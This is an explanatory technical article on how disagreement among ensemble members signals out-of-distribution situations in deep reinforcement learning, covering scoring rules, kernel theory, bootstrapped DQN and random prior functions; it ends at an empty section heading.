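# Ensemble diversity for out-of-distribution detection in deep reinforcement learning

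## How disagreement between models can signal an unfamiliar situation

In reinforcement learning (RL), a program called an agent learns by acting in an environment and receiving rewards. In deep RL, neural networks store what the agent has learned. Such an agent may do well in the conditions it was trained in and badly outside them, often with no outward sign that anything has changed. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of raising an alarm when the agent meets a state, action or transition unlike those in its training data. A person can then take over, or the agent can switch to a safe routine. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an autonomous car that parks itself at the side of the road.

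One family of detectors uses an ensemble, a set of models, called members, trained to predict the same quantity. The members should give nearly the same prediction where training data was plentiful, but where there was none they have to extrapolate, and their extrapolations may differ. The detector measures the members' disagreement on an input as the spread of their predictions, usually the variance, and uses it as the OOD score.

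### Agents, policies and values

In *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Classification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues (2020) used a simple environment, a grid of 12 by 4 squares that a wall divides into two rooms connected by two hallways. The agent starts in the left room and has to reach a goal square in the right room by moving up, down, left or right. It loses 1 point for each step, except the step onto the goal, which earns 100 points and ends the episode. The state consists of the positions of the agent, the goal and the walls. A policy is a rule that selects an action in each state.

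A good policy has to weigh later rewards as well as the next one. The return is the sum of all future rewards, each multiplied by a discount factor γ (between 0 and 1) once for every step of delay. A value function gives the expected return from a state, and a Q-function gives it for a state and an action together. With γ = 0.9, stepping onto the goal from the square beside it is worth 100. From two steps away, the best action is worth −1 + 0.9 × 100 = 89, and from three steps away, −1 + 0.9 × 89 = 79.1. An agent that knew these values would only have to choose the action with the highest one. A value model used to train a separate policy network is called a critic.

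The agent does not know the values at the start and has to estimate them from experience. In Q-learning, a standard method, an action *a* in state *s* earns a reward *r* and leads to a state *s′*, after which the estimate moves a little way towards the target

r + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′).

Only *r* in this expression comes from the environment. The rest is the model's own estimate for the next state, so the expression is a bootstrapped target.

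Bootstrapping lets errors travel. Suppose the network assigns a value of 150 to some action beside the goal that the agent has never tried, while the best action there is really worth 100. The maximum picks out the 150. The target two steps from the goal then becomes 134 instead of 89, and the one three steps away 119.6 instead of 79.1, so an error of 50 arrives as 45 and then as 40.5. Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, put this as an inequality. Write eₖ for the total error after round *k* of training and dₖ for the error newly made in fitting that round's targets. Then

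eₖ(s, a) ≤ dₖ(s, a) + γ · max over a′ of E[eₖ₋₁(s′, a′)],

where E averages over the possible next states. Old errors shrink by the factor γ and new ones join them. An agent that still interacts with its environment can try the overrated action and correct the estimate. An agent that learns from a fixed dataset cannot, and in a gridworld of their own Kumar and colleagues traced large errors spreading from poorly covered squares into well-covered ones. For a detector built on value models this has an awkward consequence: members that each bootstrap from their own estimates may disagree about a perfectly familiar square because of an unfamiliar one several steps further on.

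### What can be unfamiliar

A situation may be new because the agent has not seen the state, because it has not tried the action in a state it knows, or because the environment has begun to respond differently to the same action.

A situation can be unfamiliar because it involves a state or an action that the agent did not see in training. In an earlier gridworld experiment, Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues (2019), in *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, created unseen states by swapping the start and goal sides after training, so that the agent started on the right and the goal was on the left. Unseen actions matter most when an agent learns from a fixed dataset, because the learning target uses a maximum over actions that the data may not contain.

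Changed dynamics can leave each individual state looking normal. In *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection*, Danesh and Fern (2021) altered gravity, added wind and changed the mass, length or power of parts of simulated machines. In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) built a subtler case with a simulated lunar lander, where the fault enlarged the lander's movement only on steps when the policy fired the main engine. The lander's positions and speeds might all be ordinary, but firing the engine in a given state would lead to the wrong next state. In *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) therefore test the transition, meaning the state, action and next state together.

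Researchers also classify anomalies by cause. Nasvytis and colleagues call an anomaly sensory if it changes what the agent observes but not the environment's dynamics, and semantic if it changes the dynamics. A sensory anomaly does not always produce an unusual observation. One fault in OOD-RL-Bench replaces each observation with one from up to ten steps earlier. The lander was in that state a moment ago, so a detector that examines states one at a time finds nothing unusual.

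An ensemble's inputs limit what its disagreement can detect. A new action in a familiar state does not change the spread of state-value models, because they do not take the action as an input, but it can change the spread of Q-functions, which do. When an ensemble predicts the next state, the variance of its predictions depends on the current state and action, not on what happens next. If gravity doubles, the members may therefore keep agreeing on wrong predictions until the altered dynamics carry the agent into states it has not visited. A detector that compares the predictions with the observed next state can react at once, but it measures prediction error rather than disagreement.

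Which states are familiar to an agent also depends on how it was trained. Bykovets, Metz and colleagues (2022), in *How to Enable Uncertainty Estimation in Proximal Policy Optimization*, point out that an agent trained on a fixed dataset sees good and bad trajectories repeatedly, so it can give consistent estimates for both. An off-policy agent stores old experience and keeps training on it. An on-policy agent trains only on data from its current policy, and its networks may forget states that it visited early and later abandoned. They argue that such an agent is familiar only with a narrow band of states around its current trajectories.

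### Ignorance and chance

An out-of-distribution detector should respond only to epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data and would disappear with more of it. Predictions can also be uncertain because the environment is random or because the data does not record some causes. This is aleatoric uncertainty, and collecting more of the same data does not remove it. Sedlmeier and colleagues illustrate the difference with the task of predicting how far a car on a motorway travels in a given time. If the car's speed is not measured, the scatter in the distances is aleatoric. If speed is recorded but every car so far drove at the same speed, the uncertainty about a faster car is epistemic.

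In principle, an ensemble can separate uncertainty caused by limited data from uncertainty caused by chance. If an action earns 0 or 100 on the toss of a fair coin, every member predicts about 50 after many tosses, so disagreement is close to zero even though the next outcome is as uncertain as before. After three tosses, the members may still disagree widely.

Epistemic uncertainty is used as an OOD score because it is linked to the amount of nearby training data. Sedlmeier and colleagues (2020) cite an older result that, for generalised linear regression and multi-layer networks, epistemic uncertainty at an input is approximately inversely proportional to the density of training data there. This result applies to the uncertainty itself, which the variance of five or ten networks may estimate poorly.

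### The detection rule and its two requirements

For an input *x* and *K* members with predictions f₁(x) to f_K(x), whose mean is f̄(x), the score is

u(x) = (1/K) · Σₖ (fₖ(x) − f̄(x))².

The detector flags x as OOD when u(x) exceeds a threshold *c*. OOD examples are usually unavailable for tuning the threshold, so it has to be set using familiar data alone. Sedlmeier and colleagues set *c* to the average score on the training samples plus one standard deviation.

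Suppose five ensemble members value a familiar move at 88, 89, 89, 89 and 90, which gives a variance of 0.4. On an unfamiliar square they predict 40, 60, 75, 95 and 110, which gives a variance of 614. If the variance in training averaged 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.3, a threshold one standard deviation above the mean would be 0.8, and the detector would flag only the second case.

Setting a threshold like this means choosing how many false alarms to accept. If familiar scores followed a bell curve, about 16% of them would lie more than one standard deviation above the mean. Most detectors in OOD-RL-Bench instead use a high percentile of the scores on clean data. In their work on transition irreversibility, Mittag and colleagues calibrate the threshold on held-out clean runs. This makes sense because ensemble members tend to agree more closely on the data they were trained on than on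 new data of the same kind.

The rule has two requirements. Members must agree on familiar inputs, or ordinary operation will produce high scores and the threshold will have to rise until it misses real anomalies. They must also disagree on unfamiliar inputs. In *Diverse Projection Ensembles for Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Zanger, Böhmer and Spaan (2023) express this second requirement as a need for sufficiently diverse generalisation behaviours, meaning what trained models predict on inputs that their data did not cover. Training encourages agreement on familiar inputs because the labels pull all members towards the same answer. No labels encourage disagreement on unfamiliar inputs, and networks of the same design trained on the same data may well extrapolate alike. If all five members had valued the unfamiliar square at 150, their variance would have been zero and the agent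 would have walked on.

The two requirements can also conflict during training. Bykovets and colleagues observe that on-policy methods need each model to learn from its own recent behaviour, while detection needs models that differ. When the models behave differently and share their experience, each learns partly from data that its own policy would not have produced.

### Ways to make the members differ

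A homogeneous ensemble has members with the same architecture, loss and source of data. The members can still differ through random initialisation, where each network starts from different weights and may arrive at a different solution, or through resampling, where each member trains on a random part of the data. In 2019, Sedlmeier and colleagues gave every data point a probability of 0.2 of reaching any one of ten members, and in 2020 they used probabilities of 0.7 and 1.0. At 1.0, every member trains on all the data, so only initialisation can make them differ. All ten members were output units on top of the same hidden layers, so they were not fully separate networks.

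Random prior functions are one way to make an ensemble deliberately diverse. Each member adds the output of its own fixed, randomly initialised network to its trainable output. Suppose the right value of a move is 89. If one member's random function gives 20, its trainable part has to learn 69. If another's gives −15, its trainable part has to learn 104. Both sums are correct wherever there is data. Elsewhere, the trainable parts haven't been trained to offset the random functions, so the members' predictions can differ widely.

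A designer can also give the members different mathematical forms, as Zanger and colleagues do, so that they fit the same data but extrapolate differently. Another option is to add a diversity loss, a term in the training objective that penalizes similarity between members. Giving this term too little weight has little effect, but giving it too much can worsen the fit on familiar inputs, where the members should agree.

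Danesh and Fern tried a milder way to encourage diversity, training each model from different initial conditions and with different hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate). They did not measure how well the ensemble captured epistemic uncertainty, and their anomaly score was the average distance between the models' predictions and the actual observation. A good result with that score supports using ensembles of predictors, but it is only weak evidence that disagreement between models signals an unfamiliar situation.

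### What the members may be models of

A value model outputs one number, the expected return, while a model of the return distribution outputs the possible returns and their probabilities. For the coin toss above, the value is 50, and the return distribution puts half its probability on 0 and half on 100. A wide distribution of this kind reflects aleatoric uncertainty and does not indicate an unfamiliar situation. Epistemic uncertainty appears as differences between the ensemble members' distributions. Zanger and colleagues measure these differences with the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly the amount of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other, multiplied by how far it has to move. They used this distance as a bonus to encourage the agent to explore new places. Success at exploration suggests that disagreement is high in new places, but it does not show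 how often an alarm based on disagreement would be right.

Density models assign a probability density to an observation or a transition, without using reward. Even a single model can act as a detector, because a low density is a sign of something unusual. In an ensemble, disagreement about the density provides a second signal. Other ensembles in this field predict the next state or the policy's choice of action.

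### How to score a detector

The experiments repeatedly use two measures. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen OOD input receives a higher score than a randomly chosen familiar one. Random scoring gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The other measure, for which lower is better, is FPR at 95% TPR (false-positive rate at a true-positive rate of 95%). It is the share of familiar inputs that raise an alarm when the threshold is set to catch 95% of the OOD inputs.

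Five inputs are enough to compute both:

| Input | Score |
|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.1 |
| Familiar | 0.3 |
| OOD | 0.5 |
| Familiar | 0.6 |
| OOD | 0.9 |

Two OOD inputs and three familiar inputs make six pairs. The OOD input at 0.9 scores higher than all three familiar ones, and the one at 0.5 scores higher than two, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Catching at least 95% of the OOD inputs means catching both, so the threshold must be 0.5. The familiar input at 0.6 then raises a false alarm, so the FPR at 95% TPR is 1/3, which is high despite the AUROC of 0.83.

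AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can be used to compare detectors without choosing a threshold. Danesh and Fern used it for this reason, but it doesn't show whether a threshold set on familiar data would work in practice. With RL trajectories, both measures also need a correction because scores can drift even during a normal episode.

A detector with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms. Mittag and colleagues compared fifteen detectors in the transition study. Across six environments, the best one, which is not an ensemble method, reached an average AUROC of 0.958 and a false positive rate of 0.128 at a 95% true positive rate. At that rate, a clean episode of 500 steps would contain about 64 false alarms.

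## Why networks trained alike can be wrong together

A homogeneous ensemble can detect an out-of-distribution input only if its members, after fitting the same data, still disagree where they have no data. Most of that disagreement has to come from random initialisation. Whether it is enough depends on how much of their error the members share. For very wide networks, a theory gives the spread of the members' predictions in closed form.

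### Shared error cancels out of the variance

Suppose that on some input every member's error has the same mean and the same variance s², and that the errors of any two members have correlation r (a letter that stood for the reward earlier). Subtracting one member's prediction from another's removes whatever their errors have in common, so the expected squared difference is 2s²(1 − r). The sample variance of an ensemble is half the average squared difference over all pairs of members. Its expected value is therefore

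s²(1 − r),

whatever the size of the ensemble. This holds for the version of the variance that divides by K − 1. The score u(x) defined earlier divides by K, which makes it smaller by a fixed factor, 0.8 for five members.

If s = 10 and the mean error is zero, each member has a typical error of 10 points. With r = 0, the expected variance is 100, so the members also scatter by about 10 points. With r = 0.9, the expected variance is 10 and the scatter is about 3.2 points, although each member's typical error is still 10. Averaging hardly reduces the error at r = 0.9, since the mean of five members has a typical error of 9.6 points and the mean of infinitely many has one of 9.5. A larger ensemble makes the variance estimate more precise but does not raise its expected value.

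The meaning of r depends on which sources of randomness are considered. The example has two. Each member draws its own starting weights, and all members share circumstances such as which experience the agent happened to collect. A correlation of 0.9 means that 90% of the error variance comes from the shared circumstances. If the data stays fixed and only the starting weights vary, the correlation is zero, because the members draw their weights independently. The shared error is then a constant offset, typically 9.5 points in the example, and the members scatter around it by 3.2 points. Resampling the data turns some of the shared error into individual error, but no sample contains a square that the agent never visited, because every sample comes from the same collected experience.

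In the theory of wide networks, the data are fixed and only the starting weights vary. *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference* (Zanger, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the ensemble's sample variance then follows a scaled chi-squared distribution. For an ensemble of K members, the standard deviation of this distribution is √(2/(K − 1)) times its mean, or 71% of the mean for five members and 38% for fifteen. A small ensemble's score on a single input is therefore a rough estimate even when the theory holds exactly.

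### What a very wide network predicts away from its data

When training adjusts a network's weights to correct its prediction on one input, its predictions on other inputs change too. The neural tangent kernel Θ(x, x′) measures how strongly a correction at x′ changes the prediction at x. It is the inner product of the gradients of the network's output with respect to its weights, evaluated at x and x′. In a finite-width network, the kernel depends on the random starting weights and changes during training. In the limit of infinitely wide layers, with suitably scaled weights, the kernel depends only on the architecture and stays constant during training, so every member of a homogeneous ensemble has the same kernel.

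In this limit there is a formula for the fully trained network, provided that training minimises squared error in very small steps. Zanger, Van der Vaart and colleagues (2025), in *Contextual Similarity Distillation*, take it from earlier work by Jacot, Lee and others:

f(x) = f₀(x) + Θ(x, X) Θ(X, X)⁻¹ (Y − f₀(X)).

Here f₀ is the network before training, X the set of training inputs and Y their labels. The last bracket holds the corrections that f₀ needed on the training data. The two kernel terms turn those corrections into one for the new input x. All members have the same kernel terms and differ only in f₀.

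With a single training point x₁ and its label y, the formula is short enough to work by hand. Scale the kernel so that Θ(x, x) = Θ(x₁, x₁) = 1, and write k for the similarity Θ(x, x₁). Then

f(x) = f₀(x) + k (y − f₀(x₁)).

At the training point itself k is 1, the initial function cancels, and every member predicts y. Anywhere else, part of the initial function remains. Suppose that the initial functions have mean 0 and variance 1 at each input, and that their values at x and x₁ have correlation k, the same number as the kernel similarity. The variance between members is then 1 + k² − 2k², or

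1 − k².

For a training label of 89, this gives:

| Kernel similarity k | Average prediction at the new input | Variance between members |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 44.5 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 80.1 | 0.19 |
| 0.99 | 88.1 | 0.02 |

At k = 0.99, for example, one ensemble member might start by predicting 0.8 for the training point and 0.9 for the new input, while another predicts −1.2 and −1.1. Training raises both predictions for the training point to 89, a correction of 88.2 for the first member and 90.2 for the second. Because 99% of each correction carries over to the new input, their predictions there end at 88.22 and 88.20. If the new input is actually a pit worth −100, both are wrong by about 188 points but differ by only 0.02.

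Setting the correlation of the initial functions equal to the kernel similarity is a simplification, because in a standard network they are two different functions of the inputs. If the kernel similarity is k and the correlation is c, the variance is 1 + k² − 2kc, so k = 0.5 and c = 0.7 would give 0.55, compared with 0.75 if c equalled k. *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel* (He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh, 2020) adds a correction to each member's initial function that makes the correlation equal the kernel similarity. The spread of the ensemble then equals the uncertainty of a Bayesian model (a Gaussian process) whose prior covariance is the kernel.

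More data lowers the variance, but near-duplicates add little. If two training points each have similarity 0.5 to the new input and similarity m to each other, the variance is 1 − 0.5/(1 + m). It is 0.5 if the two points are unrelated (m = 0), and it approaches 0.75, the value for one point, as they become copies of each other. The rule of thumb that uncertainty falls with the density of nearby data therefore needs refining, and the architecture determines which data counts as nearby.

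### Blind spots that all members share

An input with high kernel similarity to the training data produces little disagreement, even if it differs in ways that matter for the task. For a fully connected network with the usual random initialization, the kernel depends only on the lengths of the two input vectors and the angle between them. Suppose an observation has 100 entries, each 1 or −1, and one changes. The angle between the old and new vectors is about 11 degrees, so their kernel similarity is high, even if the changed entry records whether a bridge is still standing.

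Whether a small variance leads to a missed alarm depends on the threshold. In theory the variance at the training points is exactly zero, so a low enough threshold would flag an input with a variance of 0.02. In operation, however, even familiar inputs differ from the training data. If their similarity to it is also about 0.99, their variance is also about 0.02, and no threshold separates them from the dangerous input. Adding members does not help here, because 1 − k² is already the variance of an infinitely large ensemble.

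Larger initial functions do not remove the blind spot either. Doubling their scale quadruples the variance on every input, so the ranking of inputs, and hence the AUROC, does not change. In this limit, the same is true of random prior functions if they have the same architecture as the ensemble members.

The variance does not depend on the labels. Changing the label in the example from 89 to 8,900 would move all the members' predictions together and leave their spread at 0.14 (the square root of 0.02). This helps detection, because erratic rewards alone do not raise the score. But it also means that the spread does not estimate the size of the error. Labels that jump sharply between neighbouring inputs are a reason to distrust any extrapolation, but the ensemble's variance does not reflect them.

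Members with different kernels would make different predictions on average. If one architecture gives the new input a similarity of 0.99 to the training point and another gives it 0.5, their average predictions are 88.1 and 44.5, and the gap grows with the label. This is the theoretical case for varying the members' architectures as well as their starting weights. *Efficient Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zanger, 2026), a doctoral thesis at Delft University of Technology, starts from a similar hypothesis, that both the number of members and the quality of their diversity limit an ensemble.

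### What bootstrapped targets change

The formulas so far assume that every member trains on the same fixed labels, but value networks usually train on bootstrapped targets. *Universal Value-Function Uncertainties* (Zanger, Weltevrede et al., 2025) extends the kernel theory to members that each bootstrap from their own estimates on a fixed dataset. The variance again does not depend on the rewards, but it now depends on the discount factor and the next states.

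One recorded transition is enough to see the effect. It leads from a familiar state and action x₁ to a next state and action x′ for which there is no data. If the two have kernel similarity 0, each trained member predicts the reward plus γ times its own initial value at x′. With γ = 0.9 the variance at x₁ is γ² = 0.81, although x₁ is in the training data and ordinary supervised training would have brought the variance there to zero. If the similarity is k, and the initial functions have the same correlation, the variance at x₁ becomes

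γ²(1 − k²) / (1 − γk)².

At k = 0.5 this is about 2.0, twice the variance before training. Each correction at x₁ also moves the prediction at x′, which moves the target again, and this process amplifies the differences between the initial functions. Such a score is a false alarm for a detector, although it correctly indicates that the value of x₁ depends on a guess.

Training all members on a common target, built from their average prediction, removes this effect. The members then agree at x₁, and any disagreement there would reflect only the data at that point. According to Zanger, ensembles with joint targets measure uncertainty about the target and typically need a separate mechanism to propagate it to earlier states. The choice of target therefore determines whether an alarm concerns the current input or later states.

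The result holds only if the policy that selects the next action is fixed and training converges. Q-learning selects the action with the highest estimated value, so the rewards can affect the variance by changing which action a member bootstraps from. Convergence is also harder to guarantee than with fixed labels. In the example, it requires γ · Θ(x′, x₁) to be smaller than Θ(x₁, x₁). If the two kernel values were 1.2 and 1, with γ = 0.9, every update would raise the target by more than the prediction, and the values would grow without bound. Zanger and colleagues note that value learning from fixed datasets does diverge in practice, and that keeping the gradients at different inputs equally long, for example by layer normalisation, helps prevent this.

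### Networks of ordinary width

In a network of finite width, the hidden layers adapt to the task (feature learning), and this changes the kernel. The kernel can then depend on the labels and differ between members, which could make an ensemble more diverse than the theory predicts, or less. For example, if the colour of the floor never affects the reward, every member may learn to ignore colour, and a floor of a new colour will then cause no disagreement. Members that start from the same pretrained network also share many features before training begins.

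In an infinitely wide network, the output units of an ensemble with shared hidden layers are statistically independent, as if each unit belonged to a separate network. Zanger and colleagues attribute this to the absence of feature learning. The gridworld detector of Sedlmeier and colleagues had ten output units on shared layers of ordinary size that did learn features, so the theorem does not guarantee that the units' errors were independent.

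The theory also assumes that each training step uses the whole dataset and that the dataset stays the same. RL agents train on small random batches, and most keep collecting data while they learn. Zanger and colleagues cite several studies with evidence that kernel predictions remain accurate for wide but finite networks, but they regard how ensembles behave under feature learning and shifting data as an open question. The formulas therefore explain how a shared blind spot can arise, but they cannot be used to determine how large it is in a particular agent.

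### Predicting the ensemble's variance with one model

If the variance follows from the kernel, there may be no need to train an ensemble at all. Under the correction of He and colleagues, the variance at x is

Θ(x, x) − Θ(x, X) Θ(X, X)⁻¹ Θ(X, x).

Computing this directly requires inverting a matrix with one row per training input, which is impractical for a typical RL dataset with millions of transitions. Contextual similarity distillation, a chapter of Zanger's thesis and the subject of the 2025 preprint, avoids the inversion. The subtracted term has the same form as a trained network's prediction, with the kernel similarities Θ(X, x) in place of the labels. A network that starts near zero and learns to predict each training input's similarity to x will therefore output the subtracted term when given x. In the one-point example, the label is k and the network's output at x is k times the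 label, or k². Subtracting that from 1 gives 1 − k², as before.

To avoid training a new network for every query, the method gives a single network a second input, the context, and the network predicts how similar the first input is to it. During training, the contexts can be the training inputs, altered copies of them, or any other unlabelled data. At test time, the query serves as both inputs. In the infinite-width limit, the calculation is exact for a query known in advance. For other queries, it relies on the network generalising to new contexts. The implementation also simplifies the kernel by computing it from only the last layer's gradients.

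Zanger and colleagues tested how well the method detects distribution shift using image classifiers rather than RL agents. They used four datasets of small greyscale images of clothing (FashionMNIST), handwritten digits (MNIST), Japanese characters (KMNIST) and letters in many typefaces (NotMNIST). They trained each classifier on one dataset and took the OOD inputs from the other three and from a version of the training dataset with altered brightness and contrast and blanked-out patches. The AUROC values below are averages over all pairings and ten random seeds. Monte Carlo dropout, one of the baselines, estimates uncertainty by switching off random units of a single network. Random network distillation trains one network to copy the outputs of a fixed, random network and uses the copying error as the score.

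| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.857 |
| Ensemble of 3 | 0.923 |
| Ensemble of 15 | 0.940 |
| Random network distillation | 0.944 |
| Similarity distillation, training images as contexts | 0.966 |
| The same, with altered copies as contexts | 0.982 |
| The same, with unlabelled images from the test distribution | 0.986 |

Going from 3 to 15 members raised the AUROC by less than 0.02, and distillation with a single extra network did better than either ensemble. This doesn't show that an infinite ensemble would reach 0.966. The gain may come from the larger effective size, but it may also come from the last-layer kernel or the separate network, which the ensembles lacked. The tuning also favoured high scores, because Zanger and colleagues chose the settings by average AUROC, with FashionMNIST as the familiar data and the other datasets as OOD examples. A deployed detector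 would seldom have such examples to tune on. The highest-scoring variant had also seen unlabelled images of the kind it was meant to detect.

They also used the estimate in RL, as a bonus for exploring new places in VizDoom, a three-dimensional maze where the agent receives a reward only at the goal. Similarity distillation was the only method compared that found the goal with all ten seeds in all three versions of the maze, though this experiment did not test detection.

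Random network distillation is closely related to an ensemble. Zanger and colleagues prove that, as the networks become infinitely wide, half its mean squared copying error over K outputs has the same distribution as the sample variance of K + 1 independently initialised networks. They tested this on a toy problem with 10 training points and 5,000 test points in three dimensions, and the gap between the two scores shrank as the networks became wider. The image experiments fit the result loosely, with random network distillation having a higher AUROC than the ensemble of fifteen on two of the four datasets and a lower one on the other two. Random network distillation needs less compute than the ensemble it replaces, but it has the same blind spots where the equivalence holds.

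Another way to save computation is to start from a trained network. In *Uncertainty Quantification with the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel*, Wilson, van der Heide and colleagues (2025) build an ensemble by sampling from linearised versions of such a network, computing the kernel from the actual finite network instead of the infinite limit. They report using several times less computation than competing methods on regression and classification tasks. The kernel can include features the network learned, but all the samples share the same kernel.

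*Universal Value-Function Uncertainties* adapts the copying idea to value functions trained by bootstrapping. A fixed random network g acts as an invented value function, and the method computes the rewards that would make it correct, g(x) − γg(x′) for each transition. A second network learns values from these rewards by bootstrapping. It can recover g only where the data covers the policy's future trajectory, and elsewhere an error remains. In the limit of infinite network width, half the expected squared error equals the variance of an ensemble of independently trained value networks.

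The experiment used a gridworld with four coloured doors, where the agent had to open the door of a given colour. The dataset came from a policy that was expert at most tasks but failed systematically at some, such as opening doors in the north wall. After training on this data, an agent could reject some of the colours at the start of an episode and then had to attempt one of the rest. On the largest grids, rejecting at random gave an average return of 3.39. Ensembles of 3, 15 and 35 value networks, all with random prior functions, reached 4.64, 6.09 and 6.53. The single-model method reached 6.72, within the margin of error of the largest ensemble. These figures measure return for the best policy found during training, so they are only indirect evidence of how well the uncertainty scores identified the tasks that lacked data.

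Plain random network distillation scored 2.25 in the same test, worse than rejecting at random. Most combinations of task and grid occurred in the dataset, so the starting situation was familiar and its novelty score carried little information. The dataset lacked examples of what would happen later, once the agent's policy departed from the one that had collected the data.

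## Value networks that differ only in their random start

Ensembles of value networks began as a way to make agents explore. In *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN*, Osband, Blundell and colleagues (2016) modified the deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that learns values by Q-learning, to produce several estimates of each action's value instead of one. The agent picks one estimate at random at the start of each episode and follows it until the episode ends. If that estimate overrates an unexplored corridor, the agent walks all the way down it and finds out what is there, whereas an agent that only takes occasional random steps keeps turning back. This kind of exploration needs estimates that differ where the agent has little experience, and out-of-distribution detection needs the same.

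### One network with several heads

Ten separate networks take about ten times as much computation to train as one. Osband and colleagues therefore let ten output branches, or heads, share the lower layers of a single network. On 49 Atari video games, the heads shared the convolutional layers, which process the image, and each head had its own layer of 512 units. Training took less than 20% longer than with one head. They acknowledge that sharing layers makes the heads less diverse.

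The heads start from different random weights, and a random mask selects each head to train on a given transition with probability p. At p = 0.2, a transition reaches two of ten heads on average, and about 11% of transitions reach none. At p = 1, every head trains on every transition. Each head computes its bootstrapped targets from its own target network, a periodically updated copy of itself. Small differences between heads can grow because each head trains on targets that contain its own earlier errors.

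In the Atari games the value of p made little difference to the score, so Osband and colleagues chose p = 1 to save computation. But on a regression problem with twenty noisy data points, they had found resampling essential for meaningful uncertainty estimates. They suggest several possible reasons for the difference. The separate targets may be enough to make the heads differ without resampling. The games are deterministic, so the recorded transitions contain no noise. Training also uses so many frames that the heads would probably see much the same data even at p = 0.5. They warn that random starting weights will not keep the heads diverse in every setting.

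"Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN" reports results on learning speed and score. The agent with ten heads reached human-level scores about 30% faster on average than an ordinary DQN, with similar peak performance. The paper also suggests that the heads' votes could serve as a measure of uncertainty where a poorly understood action is dangerous. In recorded games, the heads agreed at crucial moments and split at less important ones. Such splits could cause false alarms in an out-of-distribution detector. If two actions are equally good, the vote may divide in a state that the agent has visited thousands of times, even though the heads assign nearly identical values to both.

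### A fixed random function for each member

An agent that has never received a reward trains on targets computed entirely from its own estimates. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, point out that all members of a bootstrapped ensemble may then assign zero value to every state, including states they have never encountered. They therefore gave each member a random prior function, as described earlier. For linear models with Gaussian noise, they prove that each member is an exact sample from the Bayesian posterior if it fits noisy copies of the labels, adds a function drawn at random from the prior, and is trained with a suitable penalty on the size of its trainable part.

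They tested the idea on a grid of N rows and N columns in which the agent falls one row per step and moves left or right. Each move to the right carries a penalty of 0.01/N, and only an agent that moves right at every step receives the reward of 1. All other policies return zero or less, and random exploration needs on the order of 2ᴺ episodes to find the right one. With 20 members and grids up to N = 60, only the ensemble with random prior functions learned to solve the large grids, and its learning time grew roughly as N³. Penalising changes from the members' starting weights, a more obvious way to preserve their differences, helped little or not at all. On a second task, swinging up a hanging pole, the ensemble with prior functions was the only method to get any positive reward.

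These results do not apply directly to detection. An exploring agent needs large random functions because the value it predicts for an unknown place has to outweigh the known penalty for getting there. A detector only has to rank inputs, and in the kernel theory a larger scale leaves the ranking unchanged. But the theory assumes a perfect fit, and in practice random batches and moving targets leave some disagreement on familiar inputs too. Suppose this noise contributes a variance of 0.5 everywhere and the random functions add 0.75 on an unfamiliar input. The scores are then 0.5 for a familiar input and 1.25 for the unfamiliar one. Doubling the functions' scale quadruples their variance to 3, so the scores become 0.5 and 3.5. A random prior function may therefore help a detector by increasing disagreement on unfamiliar inputs relative to the training noise.

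Osband and colleagues also argue against Monte Carlo dropout, the single-network method mentioned earlier. They prove that duplicating every data point leaves the spread of its predictions unchanged, so the spread doesn't show whether an agent has seen something once or a thousand times. The same objection applies to an ensemble whose members all train on the full dataset, because duplicating every point also doesn't change where the average error is lowest. Resampling the data for each member removes the problem, because with a thousand copies of each point, every member's random sample closely resembles the whole dataset and the members' predictions become more similar.

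### The swapped gridworld

In 2019 Sedlmeier and colleagues used these networks to detect unfamiliar states. They trained agents for 10,000 episodes in the gridworld described earlier, with random start and goal squares. At intervals they ran the current agent in this environment and in its mirror image, with the two sides swapped, and plotted the average uncertainty of its chosen actions over 30 runs. They compared ten bootstrapped heads with p = 0.2, the same heads with random prior functions, and two dropout networks. One dropout network switched off 5% of its units at random, and the other learned its own dropout rates using a method called concrete dropout.

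With the bootstrapped heads, uncertainty in the training environment fell as the agent gathered experience and stayed below that in the mirror environment throughout training. The prior functions widened the gap. Neither dropout network separated the two environments consistently. Their uncertainty in the training environment sometimes rose with experience, and at some points exceeded that in the mirror environment. Sedlmeier and colleagues had expected this from dropout with a fixed rate, because of the proof about duplicated data, but not from concrete dropout, which can adapt its rate to the data.

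These curves show mean uncertainty, and a gap between two means does not show how well a threshold would work. If nine out of ten moves in the mirror environment scored 0.5, the same as familiar moves, and the tenth scored 100, the average would be 10.45. That is about twenty times the familiar level, yet a threshold that ignored familiar moves would miss nine out of ten moves in the mirror environment.

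The swap is also an easy change to notice. The network receives three grids of numbers marking the positions of the agent, the goal and the walls. The agent had crossed into the right half during training to reach the goal, so its position there was not new, but the goal had never been on the left. The inputs for a goal on the left were therefore zero in every training example, and gradient training does not change the weights attached to an input that is always zero. When a goal appeared there, it entered the shared layers through weights that still had their random starting values.

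The mirror environment changes only the starting conditions, and other changes would test such a detector differently. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes gridworld shifts in the starting position, the dynamics, the reward, the observation and the way the policy turns its outputs into actions. If only the rewards changed after training, the spread of the Q-values could not reflect the change, because the network does not take the reward as an input.

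### From curves to a classifier

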